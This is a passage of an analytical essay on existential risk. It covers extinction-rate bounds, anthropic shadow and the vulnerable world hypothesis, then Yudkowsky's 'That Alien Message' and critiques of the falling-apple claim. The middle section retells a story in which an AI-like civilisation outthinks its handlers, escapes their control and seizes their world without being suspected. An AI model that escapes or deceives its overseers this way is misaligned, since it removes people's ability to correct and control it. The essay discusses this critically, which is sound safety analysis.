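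But Yudkowsky was wrong about why people disagree with him. The commenter had a reason to think the war likely, and it had nothing to do with wanting the universe to be fair. Believing that a bad treaty made mass slaughter almost certain is no more comforting than believing that the slaughter depended on a single sperm. Carlsmith describes this mistake, in which Yudkowsky treats a disagreement about evidence as a failure to face facts.

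Someone else in the thread warned about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen. This applies less to Keynes, because he wrote before the war. But people tend to remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so we can't tell from one correct prediction how likely the war was.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) tests how much individual leaders matter, using data on assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. It compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed, because once an attempt is under way, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded there. Comparing countries whose leaders were murdered with all other countries would be misleading, because people are more likely to attack a leader when a country is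 already in trouble.

They found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year if the attack killed its autocrat than if he survived. So on average, the chance outcome of an attack made that difference in about one case in eight. Assassinations also changed the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

The result supports Yudkowsky's general point that large events can have small causes. It also partly supports the structural view, because in most cases the leader's death made no difference to whether the country moved toward democracy that year. An average over many autocrats can't show how much the Second World War depended on one of them, and that war was not a small-scale conflict.

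### What survival so far shows

Even if small accidents can have enormous consequences, none has wiped out humanity. People have survived for a long time, which is evidence about the hazards they lived through. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this evidence to estimate how high the risk from all natural causes combined could be, including causes nobody has thought of.

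They assume that the risk of extinction is the same every year. If that yearly risk is μ, the chance that a species survives for t years is

e<sup>−μt</sup>

People with modern anatomy have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 1.6 million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. The real risk is probably lower than that too, though this is much less certain.

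Starting earlier gives a longer record and a lower ceiling:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that leaves a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils of modern humans | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 140,000 |

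The real risk could be far below any of these figures. The same calculation works even if the risk varies from year to year, because it puts an upper limit on the average yearly risk over the whole period.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the result against other evidence. Even a high estimate for mammals is fewer than two extinctions per million years for each species. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more troubling because, by one estimate, they happen every 17,000 years, but most probably don't threaten the whole species. After the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, people in southern Africa continued to thrive.

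Even an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to only about 0.7 per cent a century. So the risk of natural extinction has been low even though the laws of nature don't guarantee human survival. The plague was far more likely to kill Yudkowsky's peasant than to wipe out the species.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

One objection to this reasoning is that no species can find its own extinction in the fossil record, so anyone who checks will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the histories that nobody could be around to observe the "anthropic shadow". They argued that it leads people who rely on the historical record to underestimate the risk of disasters that might kill everyone, and that the record should give no confidence at all about disasters that would certainly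 do so.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how far this could distort their result. They supposed that humans must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they can study their own past. If that stage arrives by chance at a constant rate, the one-in-a-million ceiling rises by a factor of only about 1.2, however low that rate is.

In a very dangerous world, the few species that ever develop science do so early. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and that science takes a million years on average. Almost every species in that world dies without science, and the rare ones that develop it do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short past. Since human scientists have found a long past, they probably don't live in such a world.

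The ceiling fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If humans needed 195,000 years to become capable of studying their past, everyone who studies it will find at least that many years of survival, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the pace depended a good deal on circumstances.

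Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction was needed. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and the fact that they could not easily have had other evidence makes no difference in itself.

The usual argument for the shadow compares survivors to someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes. Catching only big fish is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. But if the owner designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net couldn't catch them. Thomas thinks survival is like this second net, because the fact that people are still on Earth to ask the question is evidence that deadly events are rare.

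To test this, Thomas imagines a world where each generation faces some unknown chance of a huge eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Suppose half of eruptions are fatal, and a geologist in the hundredth generation finds traces of ten. The simplest estimate is that eruptions strike 10 per cent of generations. A believer in the anthropic shadow would say the true figure is probably higher, perhaps 18 per cent.

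Among worlds that still have life, a record of exactly ten eruptions is about six times as likely at a rate of 18 per cent as at 10 per cent. This is because surviving worlds tend to have had fewer eruptions than usual, so their records look milder than the true rate. But a world is about 74 times as likely to last a hundred generations if the rate is 10 per cent. Dividing 74 by six gives odds of about twelve to one in favour of 10 per cent, which was the simplest estimate. Thomas thinks defenders of the shadow consider the mild records but neglect the evidence from survival.

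Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She would exist whatever happened here, so the shadow can't affect her. If she saw that life on Earth had lasted a very long time, she would conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, and Thomas thinks people on Earth should conclude the same. Another essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, describes a planet where a catastrophe can permanently turn the sky from blue to green instead of causing extinction. People under a blue sky can reason about how often this happens just as survivors do, although a green sky would not have killed them.

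These arguments seem right, but they don't make every long run of luck reassuring. A contributor to the discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, a LessWrong essay on the same subject, gives the example of a diamond that appears only when several coins all show a 1. Nobody knows at first whether any of the coins can show a 1. If there are two coins, and each has shown a 1 at some point but never both at once, the chance of a diamond on the next throw is one in four. In the same way, near misses can show that a disaster is likely even when it hasn't happened.

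### Safe places and new dangers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the ceiling on extinction risk applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, and they give nuclear war as one it doesn't cover. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the lower of Kennedy's figures makes the risk that year about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year.

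The record for new dangers is also too short to help much. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. By the one-in-ten test, surviving that long is evidence only against yearly risks above about 1 in 35. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so for that danger t is zero. The formula then gives a 100 per cent chance of having survived so far, whatever the risk is, so the record can't rule out any level of risk.

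Humanity's past is encouraging in another way, though. In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) accepts that the laws of physics do not obviously favor people, but he is surprised by how much people can do about it within those laws. Tiny physical systems such as human beings can understand and change their surroundings, and can sustain, repair and copy themselves. Immune systems, courts and armies can make a region fairly safe. Several billion people will live past seventy, learn to read and have enough to eat for most of their lives. One can easily imagine a universe that nothing inside it could understand or control, but ours is different. Nielsen calls his position "optimistic cosmism".

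This fits well with Yudkowsky's hope that people could build guardrails. Nielsen adds in a footnote that only people in a universe of this kind could wonder about it.

But Nielsen doubts that it will last. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", from 2019, holds that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governance changes a great deal. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If the hypothesis is true, the understanding that lets people build safe places also leads them to the means of destroying those places. Nielsen writes that this strains his habitual optimism, especially because of superintelligence.

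The absence of natural accidents is poor evidence about new weapons, which usually come from directed search rather than chance. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) gives the example of "ice-nine", an imaginary form of ice that would freeze the oceans if any of it ever formed. Some people take comfort in the argument that if ice-nine were possible, some would have formed by now. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

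Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coating that keeps it from reacting. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that spreads through the sand and consumes everything in its path. Their long history without fire would give them no warning.

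Nielsen doesn't claim that Earth is like this. He quotes Bostrom, who regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen adds that the answer doesn't depend on physics alone. For example, whether a new germ can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it.

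## How could a fast mind outthink its handlers on little evidence?

Going straight to a dangerous arrangement of matter requires knowing a lot about how matter behaves. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could learn this from much less evidence than people need, and much faster than the people in charge of it could follow. He makes the argument through a story in which humans play the part of the AI.

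### The flickering stars

The story is set on an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 by our scale and one person in a thousand, rather than one in a million, has Einstein's ability. One night, stars scattered across the galaxy begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are evenly timed only as seen from Earth, so whoever is causing them seems to intend them for Earth.

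Each change is one bit, a choice between two possibilities, in this case bright and dim. People soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32. The second group differs from the first in only 7 places, whereas two groups made by tossing a coin would differ in about 16. After about four and a half hours, the whole sequence starts to repeat itself with small differences. This suggests a picture arriving row by row, with 512 cells in a row and 32 bits in each cell. The stars stop after 256 rows, so the picture contains

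32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits

and takes almost seven weeks to arrive. Then nothing happens for ten years.

Physicists and cryptographers use the time to develop theories, and two survive. One is that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space, flattened onto a grid much as a photograph flattens three dimensions into two. The other is that it shows one moment in a world of cells that follow fixed rules, like the Game of Life. People put little trust in complicated theories adjusted to fit the whole picture, so they show only the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

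More pictures arrive at intervals of ten years:

- **The second** looks like the first with some of the objects slightly moved, and nothing like what the leading cell theories predicted. The first 128 bits, about two minutes' worth, are enough to show this.
- **The third** reveals how the objects' speeds are changing, and physicists have to revise their account of the forces heavily.
- **The fourth** adds little, because changes in acceleration turn out not to matter.
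- **The fifth, sixth and seventh** look almost exactly as people expected.

In about seventy years, people have used seven still pictures to work out a good part of the physics of a universe they have never visited. To keep humans doing the thinking, Yudkowsky has to add an artificial rule that the hardware of any powerful AI built on this Earth melts.

The pictures come from aliens in that other universe, who are simulating the Earth. The humans stand for an AI, and the aliens for its handlers, the people who run, question and watch over it. Thousands of years later, the humans realise that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock", and conclude that their makers are not very bright. During half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens, the humans escape the aliens' control and gain power over the aliens' world without the aliens suspecting.

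Several readers wrote in the comments that the story's point had surprised them. By the time they understood it, they had sided with the AI for the whole story.

### Sixty billion times faster

The humans learn more from each bit than the aliens do, and they have far more time to think about it. Yudkowsky treats these two advantages as one in his closing lines, although a mind could have either without the other.

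In the story, half a billion years, or about 183 billion days, pass for the humans while three days pass for the aliens, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast. The ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, who are showing the humans a video at 200 frames a second.

Yudkowsky used a much lower figure in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter he wrote for a book on global catastrophes. There he imagines an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person, whose nerve cells fire only about 200 times a second. The two speeds compare like this:

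| Time that passes for the handlers | Thinking time at a million times their speed | Thinking time at 60 billion times their speed |
|---|---|---|
| Five thousandths of a second | about an hour and a half | 10 years |
| One second | 12 days | about 1,900 years |
| One minute | almost 2 years | about 115,000 years |
| Three days | about 8,200 years | half a billion years |

The story is a poor forecast because its speed is 60,000 times the chapter's. At the chapter's speed, the humans would need 500 alien years to do what they do in three days. But even that speed allows eight thousand years of thought in three days, which is more than any handler could keep up with. In the chapter, Yudkowsky infers that everything might depend on the first AI to reach some critical level of ability, because it could act before anyone responded. He writes there that "someone must get Friendly AI right on the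 first try", which states the first-try claim more plainly than any of the essays.

Speed helps a mind little if it lacks the intelligence to use it. The chapter quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The humans in the story are both faster and cleverer than the aliens, and their ordinary students are about as able as the aliens' Einsteins.

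The humans win by speed rather than numbers, because they can do all of this thinking before the aliens have done much at all. For most of the half billion years, only nine people are awake while the rest of humanity lies frozen. That adds up to about 4.5 billion person-years, less than the world's present population lives through in a single year.

Speed also makes evidence scarcer. One commenter on *That Alien Message* pointed out that learning about the world takes experiments, some of which need new equipment and time to run. An experiment that takes the aliens an hour would keep the humans waiting about seven million years. If a fast mind needed as much evidence as people do to learn, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on his other claim, that a better mind could learn much more from the data it already has.

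Another commenter thought the moral was rather weak, since it was only that people might be in danger if they built a machine equal to billions of very clever humans, ran it a hundred trillion times faster than themselves and then ignored it. Somebody replied that this doesn't make lesser machines safe. Both were right, because Yudkowsky chose an overwhelming advantage for his story, which doesn't show how small an advantage would be enough.

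### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky wrote the story partly to answer people who told him there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, and says that one more bit can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about whether the next star will brighten or dim, and that the hypotheses predicting "bright" have a combined probability of p. With probability p the star brightens, which rules out all the others, whose share is 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it dims, which rules out a share of p. The average share ruled out is

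p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half. A lucky bit can do better. If hypotheses worth only 1 per cent predict "bright" and the star does brighten, the other 99 per cent are gone at once. But this happens one time in a hundred, and a bit like that removes only about 2 per cent on average.

Repeated halving is very powerful. Someone who starts with a billion equally likely hypotheses needs only 30 ideal bits to find the right one, because 2<sup>30</sup> is slightly more than a billion. If each bit removed only a quarter of what remained, the same search would take about 72 bits. A commenter made this comparison with one bit arriving each day, and joked that the better reasoner would blow up the other's planet while the other was still working. (His figures for a billion hypotheses, 20 days and 49, are really the ones for a million.)

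The advantage Yudkowsky describes is overwhelming only if people use evidence far less efficiently than the limit allows. A reasoner who eliminates a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit, instead of half, needs only about 2.4 times as much data, which is hardly enough to leave that reasoner helpless against an ideal one. If each bit eliminated only a millionth of the remaining hypotheses, singling out one in a billion would take about 21 million bits. Yudkowsky believes that people are this wasteful or worse. He says that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using his evidence efficiently.

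He mentions two other limits. A repetitive message can't convey more than its compressed version, so the four million bits of the first picture contain much less than four million bits of information. And a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

One reader doubted that an AI could work out its makers' psychology from a video of a falling rock, since many kinds of creature might have filmed the same thing. Another reader, Marcello, answered that the AI could learn the strength of gravity, the density of the air and even which colours its makers see, since they had built the camera for their own eyes. The first reader accepted that such facts would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but said they would still fit a wide range of psychologies and so give the AI little idea how to manipulate anyone.

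The doubter seems to have the stronger argument, and the story supports him. Its humans learn physics from the first few pictures, but they learn about the aliens' minds by watching the aliens move and communicate, and later by talking with them. Handlers who question an AI all day give it much more evidence about their minds than a falling rock would.

### The ideal predictor

To show how high the limit is, Yudkowsky refers to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every hypothesis a computer could run, favouring simpler ones. It combines Bayes's theorem with algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it as a general account of inductive reasoning in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

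The LessWrong Wiki's *Solomonoff induction* informally describes the method, which treats each possible program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then uses the rest to predict what comes next, counting each according to its weight.

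Before any data arrive, the probability that they will begin with a particular string x is

M(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum covers every program that makes a given computer print something beginning with x, except those that only add unused bits to another such program. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, M(x) would be the chance that its output began with x. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call this prior "in some sense universal". Legg also argued with Yudkowsky about timing.

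Suppose only two programs still fit the data. One is 100 bits long and predicts that the next star will brighten, and the other is 105 bits long and predicts that it will dim. The shorter program has 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives brightening a probability of 32 in 33, or about 97 per cent. If the star dims, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

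Solomonoff induction also has a guarantee, which the encyclopedia article *Solomonoff induction* calls completeness. If the data come from any computable process, the method's total expected error is limited by the length of the shortest program for that process, however long the data continue. So if a short program describes the world, the method can't go on being badly wrong about it.

Nobody can build one, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, and deciding which of them belong in the sum would mean solving the halting problem, as Alex_Altair (2022) explains on LessWrong. The halting problem is to tell, for any program, whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program. Running a program can't show that it will never finish, because even one that has run for a thousand years might finish the next day.

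Yudkowsky uses the method only as a standard of comparison. He asks readers to imagine an infinitely powerful computer that simulates every universe with simple physics, looking for ones in which an Earth sees its stars flicker in exactly this order. Any feature of the message even slightly correlated with a fact about the senders would then be evidence about that fact. He adds that such a computer would contain every conscious being that a computation can produce, which "scarcely seems ethical", so he is glad it is only a formalism.

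His civilisation of Einsteins falls far short of this standard. He thinks that when people hear something has a limit, they assume the limit is about the size they are used to. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

This is a good reply to anyone reassured that a limit exists, but it doesn't show that a real machine could get close to that limit. Solomonoff induction wastes no data because it uses infinite computation, and a machine with finite hardware would need a less demanding way to find good hypotheses. Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never use its evidence with anything like full efficiency. The limit is far above human reasoning, but the mathematics doesn't show how far above human reasoning a machine could get.

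Speed also helps here, because thinking longer about the same data can bring a reasoner closer to the limit, though it can't raise it. The people in the story have ten years to think about each picture.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's best-known example, set in our own world, is a superintelligence that revises its beliefs by Bayes's theorem and sees through a webcam. He says that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curving of space and time. He claims only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps still behind Newton's, and not that the machine would know it to be true.

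He chose the third frame because it takes three positions to reveal an acceleration. One frame shows where the apple is. A second shows how far it has moved, and so its average speed. Only a third can show that the speed has changed. With a tenth of a second between frames, an apple falling from rest would give these figures:

| Frame | Distance fallen | Distance since the previous frame | Increase in that distance |
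|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | | |
| 2 | 4.9 cm | 4.9 cm | |
| 3 | 19.6 cm | 14.7 cm | 9.8 cm |
| 4 | 44.1 cm | 24.5 cm | 9.8 cm |

A speed that increases by 9.8 centimetres per tenth of a second, every tenth of a second, matches the familiar acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. Three frames are enough to calculate the acceleration, but checking that it stays the same takes a fourth. In the story, likewise, the third picture changes the theory of forces and the fourth confirms that nothing more complicated is needed.

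Yudkowsky adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass. Even when the blade is still, its curve suggests that something is pulling it down while its stiffness holds it up. In the story, too, physicists start guessing at balanced forces from the first picture, before they have seen anything move.

A few days earlier, in *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky had listed the steps from an acceleration to general relativity. The machine sees that the distance fallen grows as the square of the time. It invents calculus and generalises this into Newton's laws. Then it notices that in Newton's theory objects pull on each other across empty space, and looks for alternatives in which influences pass only between neighbouring places. This leads it to the idea of a maximum speed that is the same for every observer, and finally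 to general relativity as a theory that "might be worth testing".

Only the first of these steps uses the apple; the rest depend on mathematics and a sense of what a good physical law looks like. Critics have since tried to work out whether a few frames of video could support these conclusions, but Yudkowsky thought they could because a human had done something similar.

### How Einstein used his evidence

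In the two days before *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky posted two essays arguing that scientists waste most of their evidence. In *Faster Than Science*, from 20 May 2008, he calls academic science "a highly inefficient processor of evidence". Scientists have prejudices and follow the crowd, and each time one of them changes their mind for a bad reason, it takes more evidence to change it back. Science still reaches the truth, he says, by piling up so much evidence that even scientists can't ignore it.

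He also argues that most of the work in science happens before the experiment. Suppose the right equation is one of the roughly 4 billion that can be written in 32 bits, all equally likely at first. Raising its probability to 10 per cent takes about 29 bits of evidence, and raising it from there to 90 per cent takes only about 6 more. A scientist who proposes the right equation as a serious possibility must therefore already have most of the evidence needed to be confident of it, whether or not they realise it.

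Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Einstein's Arrogance* had applied this to a famous remark. In 1919, when astronomers were about to test general relativity by observing an eclipse, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the result went against him. He replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord." The essay argues that Einstein probably had good reason to be sure of his theory, even though the reply sounds arrogant. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and a test worth only 20 bits would leave about a hundred candidates. If Einstein had enough evidence to find the right theory at all, he was unlikely to have had only just enough. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has counted the theories Einstein was choosing among.

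*Einstein's Speed*, posted on 21 May, discusses where that evidence came from. Einstein had almost no observations that conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. The main one was that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory allows, and Yudkowsky believed Einstein used it only as a final check. Einstein started from principles instead. A person in a closed room can't tell how fast the room is moving, so he looked for laws in which absolute speed plays no part, and then tried to extend this to acceleration. He also knew that the mass that makes an object hard to push always matches the mass that makes it heavy, which suggested that gravity and inertia are the same thing.

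In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein studied the known laws of physics and worked out what the next one would be like. He was still learning from data, but the data were about the general character of physical law.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where nobody reasons like this. Its physicists explain Mercury's orbit by adding a correction to Newton's theory. They add another when they find that clocks in aeroplanes run slightly fast, and more as new observations come in, until someone notices that one simple set of equations covers all the corrections. They are then certain that nobody, not even a perfect superintelligence, could have found those equations without all that data, although our own history shows otherwise.

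Yudkowsky's version slightly simplifies the history. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier form of general relativity on Mercury, and it accounted for less than half of the planet's unexplained motion. So Einstein got at least one correction from the data before he reached the final equations.

Yudkowsky warns against drawing too simple a lesson from Einstein's success with little evidence. When several scientists work on a puzzle, the one who needs the least evidence solves it first, and history remembers that person but forgets those who guessed from equally little evidence and were wrong. He doesn't think Einstein was merely lucky, since there were too many possible theories to find the right one by chance, and Einstein succeeded several times in a row. Yudkowsky still tells readers to get all the evidence they can, and to rely on pure thought only when experiments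 are too expensive or dangerous.

Einstein's success is good evidence that a better reasoner can manage with fewer new observations. But he needed few new ones because other people had spent centuries observing nature and had summarised their results in laws he could study. A machine that had seen only an apple would have no such laws to start from. One commenter on *That Alien Message* thought this made little practical difference, because an AI that could read the internet would have everything humanity has learned, even if it could not send messages out.

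## How much can really be learned from little data?

Readers of *That Alien Message* began disputing its falling-apple example as soon as the story appeared. One of them, Pearson, argued that if Yudkowsky was right, a program that prefers simple explanations should arrive at something like general relativity after seeing a bent blade of grass or three frames of a moving ball. Pearson suggested testing this with OOPS, an existing program that searches for other programs, or with AIXItl, a theoretical agent based on a computable relative of Solomonoff induction. Pearson didn't expect either to produce anything like modern physics, and promised to stop work on any AI that did until somebody had solved Friendliness.

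Yudkowsky answered that anyone who can play this game with an AI has either solved Friendliness already or is as good as dead. He called the result "some expensive experimental evidence". His answer follows from his views, but it means that no safe experiment could confirm the claim, and a failure by the programs of 2008 would have been weak evidence about a superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that general relativity fits badly with quantum mechanics and is probably wrong somewhere, so a clever enough machine might offer a better theory and be marked down for it.

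The claim therefore has to rest on argument, and Yudkowsky's general position is more moderate than his example. He would bet against any mind ever coming close to full use of its data. He needs to claim only that a superintelligence could come much closer than people do, and he uses the apple to illustrate how much closer.

A commenter called Caledonian2 objected that people can make such inferences only because they already have so much experience. Einstein's brain had organised itself around years of seeing and handling things. Caledonian2 wrote that Einstein's mind would go mad and die if someone put it in a fast computer and showed it one picture every ten years. By one estimate, a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, so the four million bits in the story's first picture equal less than half a second of looking.

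The objection doesn't refute the claim about the apple, because engineers might build into a machine what a brain learns from experience. But the engineers would have learned it from the world too. The objection does make the story a poor example of learning from little data, because its humans already know all the mathematics and physics of their own Earth when they see the first picture.

### What a webcam can measure

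In the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the example. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would deduce the theory from the pictures and give it a decent probability, since even random typing could produce the equations.

A machine could learn a good deal from a few pictures of an apple. A single picture rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second picture, marks near its middle have moved further than marks near its edge, and some have vanished on one side while others have appeared on the other. From these changes, a clever mind could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. The third picture can reveal acceleration.

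After that, additional frames quickly become less useful. Once twenty frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more useful information than a toy camera would. The number of bits in a video is therefore a bad guide to how much anyone can learn from it.

An ordinary webcam takes about 30 frames a second. Between one pair of frames and the next, the distance an apple falls grows by

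9.8 × (1/30)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.011 metres

or about 1.1 centimetres. If each pixel covers a millimetre, three frames are enough to measure this to within about 20 per cent. So a webcam really can detect that the apple accelerates, and roughly how fast.

Watching two apples fall can't show that masses attract each other, as Newton's theory of gravity says. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. titotal puts the resulting movement at one atom's width in ten seconds. Calculating it from the force and the apple's mass gives about a dozen times that, which is still only slightly more than a millionth of a millimetre. The apples would seem not to attract each other at all, which looks like evidence against Newton.

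Henry Cavendish measured such a pull in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody performs such an experiment by accident.

To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose something lies out of view, about 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as anything in the picture. Other explanations don't need such an object. The ground might push or pull everything equally, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Even if the machine thought of a planet, it couldn't check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface.

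Another of titotal's alternatives is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that a person in a small closed cabin can't tell whether the cabin is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. So a machine that couldn't decide between the planet and the spaceship would have noticed something important, though it would still have no evidence that masses attract.

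### Newton or Einstein

Suppose the machine has thought of both theories anyway. For an apple that falls one metre, the correction that relativity makes to Newton's prediction is of the order of

gh/c<sup>2</sup> = (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−16</sup>

where h is the height of the fall and c is the speed of light. One part in 10<sup>16</sup> of a metre is less than a tenth of the width of a proton. A one-millimetre pixel is ten trillion times as wide.

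More video would not help. Suppose software could locate the apple to a tenth of a millimetre in every frame, and its errors were purely random. Averaging n frames would shrink the error by a factor of √n, so it would take about 10<sup>24</sup> frames to make the error as small as the effect. At 30 frames a second, filming them would take about 10<sup>15</sup> years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years.

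For all practical purposes, then, every frame is as likely under Newton's theory as under Einstein's. By Bayes's theorem, the machine should give the same odds between the two theories after seeing the apple as it did before, so its preference depends entirely on which theory it finds simpler.

The readers who replied to titotal argued mostly about this question. One pointed out that an observed force that fits Newton's formula fits general relativity equally well, so it can't be a reason to prefer Newton's theory. People find Newton's theory much simpler, but that may be because of how they learn physics. Einstein's equations might look just as simple to a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved space.

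titotal replied that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols to write out and is much easier to compute. The reader answered that ease of computing is a different thing. A programmer who simulates a falling apple will round off its position, without believing that positions in the real world come in steps. titotal then conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism. But a machine with three frames would know none of that. The reader said they weren't defending the three-frame claim anyway and didn't think anything important depended on it.

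titotal seems to have the better of this exchange as far as the apple is concerned. Under Solomonoff induction, if general relativity needed a program only 40 bits longer than Newton's theory did, the machine would favour Newton by about a trillion to one, and nothing in the video could reduce those odds.

A hypothesis about the video has to describe a camera, a planet and an apple as well as the laws of physics, and one reader thought these would take many more bits to describe than the laws. The machine might accept stranger laws if they made the rest of the description shorter. Someone else thought a megabyte or so might cover the laws and the link to the camera, and that a gigabyte of video could plausibly be enough to find them. Nobody in the discussion had a way to settle the figure.

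In the essay, titotal asked readers to study two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and work out how a machine might infer relativity from them. titotal then revealed that both were computer graphics. Neither program contained any theory of gravity, so a mind that confidently inferred one would have been wrong about where the pictures came from. Some readers still thought a machine could reason that only certain laws allow apples and people who film them. But that reasoning depends heavily on assumptions about what kinds of world are likely, which don't come from the pictures.

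### Thinking of a theory without evidence for it

Yudkowsky may have meant only that general relativity would be among the theories the machine thought of, since he remarked that Riemann had developed its geometry before Einstein had a use for it.

On that reading the claim could well be true, but the apple contributes very little. A mind with enough time could list the simplest mathematical theories without observing anything, and the list would include general relativity along with an enormous number of false theories. By Yudkowsky's own argument in *Faster Than Science*, a mind that has listed the right equation among billions of others has hardly begun the work of identifying it.

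Having the list does save work later, though, because it shows which measurement to make. Someone who knew only Newton's theory would have no reason to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, but with both theories they could calculate that the two predict different positions for those stars. One good set of photographs would then do more to decide between the theories than any amount of film of falling apples.

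Sometimes even the right experiment leaves a choice between theories. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how physicists responded to an 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, a substance thought to carry light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide it, while Einstein did without the ether, and the measurement fitted both theories.

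### Twenty-eight letters

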